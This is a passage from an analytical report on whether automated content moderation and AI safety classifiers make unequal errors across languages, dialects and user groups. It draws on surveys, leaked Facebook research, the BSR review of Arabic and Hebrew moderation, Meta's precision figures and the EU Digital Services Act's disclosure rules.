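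Nearly half of the specialised safety models scored an F1 of 53.1% or less at judging whether a request was safe. About half the requests were unsafe, so guessing would have scored around 50%. Larger models were not necessarily better, as the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma outscored the 27-billion one. Models that were better at recognising unsafe requests often had a larger performance gap between English and the African languages. General-purpose language models did better than the specialised ones.

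These are requests to a chatbot, so the scores don't show how often a platform would wrongly remove an African user's post. They also don't show that the models treat a language as a sign of ethnicity, since a model can fail in Yorùbá simply because its training data included little Yorùbá. Training on the new dataset improved small safety models considerably, and they then performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

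Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on hate speech in eleven languages, using hateful and harmless sentences that share the same words. They compared how well each system ranked the sentences with how accurately individual native speakers judged them. The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety tools, which gives them an interest in showing that existing systems fail, but the test sentences are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

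Their results also show that audits can mislead when they count only wrongful flags. A system that works poorly in a language may flag very little in it, so its speakers appear well treated even though abuse against them stays online. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. At a threshold of 0.7, a post using the Hindi word would have stayed online, leaving the Hindi speaker it targeted unprotected.

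## What platform records and users' reports show

An audit with chosen texts can show how a model scores a post, but not whose posts a platform removes. Removals also depend on what people write, which posts other users report, where the platform sets its threshold and what its reviewers decide. Outsiders can rarely measure these removals because they can't see the removed posts or the model's scores. Even the platform usually has no record of its users' race or religion. Most of the evidence therefore comes from users who describe their own removals, or from internal research that employees leaked or companies chose to publish.

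### What users say they lost

In autumn 2020, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 American adults for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). They asked participants whether a social media site had taken down their content or accounts in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". Overall, 29% reported this for content and 12% for accounts. These rates don't describe Americans in general, because the survey recruited extra trans people, members of ethnic minorities and conservatives.

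| Comparison | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Trans / cisgender | 46% / 26% | 19% / 10% |
| Conservative / moderate | 34% / 25% | 21% / 10% |
| Black / white | no significant difference | 16% / 10% |

After adjustment for age, income, politics and other characteristics, the estimated odds of losing an account were 4.0 times as high for trans people as for others. They were 2.9 times as high for conservatives as for moderates, and 2.5 times as high for Black people as for white people.

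In a second survey, 207 trans, Black or conservative people who had lost content or an account described what happened. Some belonged to more than one group.

| What the site removed | Conservative (70) | Trans (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| "Adult" content that seemed to follow the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
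| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Tumblr removed a trans participant's selfie in which tape covered their chest, although its rules allowed the image. A Black participant lost a post about anti-racism and believed this was because it mentioned white people negatively. Haimson and colleagues conclude that sites usually removed conservatives' posts for breaking the rules, while many of the trans and Black participants' posts followed the rules or fell into a grey area. That conclusion depends on the researchers' judgement of posts they knew only from participants' descriptions, and they disclose that they are all politically liberal.

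Almost all these removals concerned a post's topic. Only 3 of the 207 people mentioned a slur they had applied to themselves, and 11 mentioned swearing or similar language. Dialect may still have contributed to some removals without users knowing, because they can't see their posts' scores. Someone whose dialect pushed a heated comment over the threshold would probably learn only that the comment had broken a rule.

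The survey can't show who or what made the decision either. Of 200 people who had lost content, 68% thought the platform had removed it, 23% thought another user acting as a moderator had, and 14% weren't sure. A removal by the platform could come from a classifier, a paid reviewer or a complaint by a hostile user.

Differences in how often people post about certain topics could also produce a gap without any difference in treatment. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1% of acceptable posts about sex or politics, whoever writes them. Someone who writes 20 such posts a year has an 18% chance of losing at least one, compared with 10% for someone who writes 10. A survey would find that people who write 20 are almost twice as likely to have lost a post, although the false positive rate is the same for both groups.

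DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023) cites Haimson and colleagues' survey as part of the "clear evidence" that excessive removals disproportionately harm marginalised groups. The survey is good evidence that trans and Black users experience more removals they consider wrong, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

### Instagram's tests of automatic bans

In mid-2019, Facebook's own researchers, who had better data, studied proposed rules for the automated system that removes Instagram accounts for bullying and other violations. Under those rules, American users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested they were white. The figure comes from a July 2020 NBC News report, quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Ignored Racial Bias Research, Employees Say*. NBC's sources were two current employees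 and one former employee, all anonymous.

Some news reports changed the claim. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* says the company introduced the system despite the finding, which makes the 50% sound like a measurement of rules in force. The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram's Algorithm Banned Black Users* says instead that Instagram adopted a modified version of the rules and did not let its researchers test it. The 50% therefore describes rules that the company changed before using them, and the gap under the final version is unknown.

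The company replied that the researchers' method was flawed. It may have been, because they had to estimate users' race from their activity. If the banning system used some of the same activity, the overlap could have widened the measured gap. The same can happen when researchers estimate dialect from the words that a moderation model also scores. But a flawed method would have been a reason to repeat the study with a better one. According to the employees, executives instead told the researchers to stop and not to share the findings with colleagues.

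The figure also lacks a baseline, so "50% more likely" could mean an increase from 2 to 3 bans per 10,000 users or from 2 to 3 per 100. It doesn't separate wrongful bans from correct ones either.

### Rules that ignored race

Facebook's hate speech systems long treated attacks on white people and attacks on Black people alike. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly drew on internal documents for their December 2020 Washington Post story, *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. They reported that these "race-blind" practices had made the company more vigilant about slurs against white users, while it deleted innocuous posts by people of colour. Facebook had begun to re-engineer its systems to focus on "the worst of the worst", which included slurs against Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people.

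"Race-blind" here refers to the group under attack, not to the person posting. If a rule treats hostile generalisations about white people like any others, a classifier will learn to associate mentions of white people with violations. Black users who write about racism may then lose more posts, as some participants in Haimson and colleagues' study reported. This can happen even if the classifier has learned nothing about dialect.

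Executives resisted the plan, according to a November 2021 Washington Post story that the Press Herald republished. Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, and others feared that the new system would favour some vulnerable groups over others. The company eventually adopted what the Post called "half-measures".

According to the same story, republished by IBW21, the independent civil rights auditors Facebook hired in 2018 said nobody told them the details of the research. The Post concluded that the documents largely confirmed civil rights groups' complaints about which hate speech stayed online. The documents are therefore stronger evidence that Facebook missed attacks on minorities than that it wrongly removed minorities' posts.

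### Arabic and Hebrew

The documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook included a statistic about errors by the company's terrorism-detection algorithms. York and McSherry call the statistic "jarring". As usually reported, the algorithms wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time.

The 77% figure probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts they deleted were harmless. It can't mean that they deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, because that would have left Arabic Facebook nearly empty. If 3 of every 10,000 posts are terrorist content, a classifier that catches all three and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest will make 13 deletions, of which 10, or 77%, are mistakes. That error rate is a serious problem for the people whose posts are deleted, but it can't show a disparity between languages unless it is compared with the equivalent rate for another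 language.

A review by the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), published in September 2022, compared Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content. Meta commissioned it after its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination of bias in the two languages. BSR drew on internal data, individual cases and interviews about May 2021, when violence broke out in Israel and Gaza.

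BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its automated systems flagged potential violations in Arabic at a much higher rate before anyone reported them. That difference can arise without a model learning a proxy, because a classifier built only for Arabic exposes mainly Arabic speakers to its mistakes.

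BSR also thought that Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the labels in the training data probably reproduced the mistakes of reviewers who lacked knowledge of the language and culture. Scarce examples and label bias can affect African American English in the same way. But BSR offered this explanation as a possible cause for Meta to investigate and published no error rates by dialect.

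Other causes had little to do with classifiers. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations restricted praise of Hamas, which governed Gaza, even in posts about its role in government. Violations of this policy carried heavy penalties, so mistaken enforcement harmed Palestinians more. A contractor also blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for the mosque in Jerusalem, while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade.

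BSR concluded that Meta's policies and practices had an unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but found no evidence of intentional bias. It had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules, and a rate per user is not a false positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted more about the fighting than Hebrew speakers, they could have lost more acceptable posts per person even with equal error rates. BSR relied partly on information from Meta and stated that its work was not an audit. Meta described the work as rapid due diligence rather than a full human rights assessment.

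In Meta's reply to BSR, *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, human rights director Sissons (2022) committed the company to 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and 4 in part. Meta was still assessing 6 and had declined 1. BSR had recommended developing working Hebrew classifiers, sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect, and considering a separate classifier for each dialect.

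### Meta's averages

Meta now publishes an estimate of how often its removals are correct. Reviewers label a sample of the content it has acted on, and Meta calculates the share that broke the rules, which it calls precision (*Precision*, 2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

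A platform's removals can be 91% correct overall but wrong much more often for one group than for another. Suppose it removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 from group A and 9,000 from group B. If 700 of the removals from A and 8,400 of those from B are correct, overall precision is 91%, but 30% of the removals from A are wrong, compared with about 7% of those from B.

Publishing precision for each group would help, but equal precision would not mean equal treatment. If 91% of removals are correct in both groups, and the platform removes 100 of every 1,000 posts by group A but 20 of every 1,000 by group B, it wrongly removes 9 of every 1,000 posts by A and about 2 of every 1,000 by B. To compare false positive rates, researchers would also need to know how many acceptable posts each group wrote.

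Averages can also hide short-lived problems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during a very brief period in late 2025, but the company described its rate of mistakes that quarter as otherwise consistent.

Meta's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers has the same limitation. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* traces the claim to tests conducted since March 2026. The total number of mistakes could fall by 13% even if the number affecting one group doubled.

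| | Human reviewers' mistakes | New system's mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by group A | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Posts by group B | 900 | 670 | −26% |
| All posts | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

Before deploying the new systems, Meta compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so the test would miss mistakes that both make. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, from heise online, reports that Meta's moderation models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, which makes shared mistakes plausible.

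Meta expects the new systems to improve moderation outside English. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and the company says they understand regional slang and cultural nuance. The announcement doesn't include error rates by language, so it doesn't show how accurately the systems moderate each one.

The employees who complained to the Guardian in November 2026 described problems that could affect some groups more than others. They said that the systems miss nuance outside English and that some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. According to Harrison Dupré, they also believe users now have a harder time getting mistakes corrected, which would especially harm groups whose posts the system misreads most often. But the employees provided examples and impressions, not error rates, so their complaints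 don't establish a disparity.

Outside groups' counts of takedowns have a similar weakness. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly average rose about sixfold, but part of the increase could be because more people knew where to report a takedown. The counts also don't show how many takedowns were mistakes or how many a classifier caused.

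Meta denied political bias and told the Guardian that everyone "is subject to the same set of rules", but the same rules can produce unequal errors. Meta says it tests the new systems for fairness and builds in protections against bias, but its announcements don't include results from those tests. It also doesn't break down its headline precision figures by users' race, religion or dialect.

### What European law requires platforms to disclose

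The EU's Digital Services Act requires more disclosure than Meta's voluntary reports provide. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. Meta (2025) published Facebook's figures under both articles for January to June 2025.

A breakdown by official EU language could show that a platform's tools make more mistakes in Maltese than in German, but it doesn't cover Arabic or Turkish, which many EU residents speak. The law also doesn't require separate figures for dialects or groups of authors. The reports' other breakdowns serve different purposes. For example, Meta divides EU governments' requests to act on content by country and alleged violation.

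The way a platform measures error can also hide a disparity. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts by each of two groups and counts a mistake only when it reverses a removal on appeal. If the first group appeals 40% of these removals and the second appeals 10%, and every appeal succeeds, the platform will record 400 mistakes for the first group and 100 for the second. The second group will appear better treated, but its members may appeal less because they find the forms hard to read or don't expect to be heard.

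Platforms must also give users a reason for each removal and disclose whether they used automation. Online platforms other than small ones send these statements to a public database. Researchers can use it to count automated removals by type of violation, but they can't compare groups of authors because the law excludes personal data. They also can't check whether the removals were correct, because the database doesn't include the original posts.

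The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess every year the risks that their services, including their moderation systems, pose to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Independent auditors then check whether the platforms have met their obligations under the Act. Auditors may look for unequal error rates, but the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to calculate error rates by race or dialect, so a clean audit doesn't establish that they are equal. Platforms can also withhold confidential information from the published versions of their risk assessments and audit reports.

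The most promising of these provisions is Article 40, which lets approved researchers request internal data to study such risks. In principle, they could obtain a sample of posts, including removed ones, with the model's scores and the platform's decisions, and have people who know the relevant dialects label the posts.

A platform can't hand over group information it never recorded, so researchers would still need a voluntary survey, a group estimator or both. The access is also limited to research on risks in the EU, so researchers couldn't use it to measure how Facebook treats African American English in the United States.
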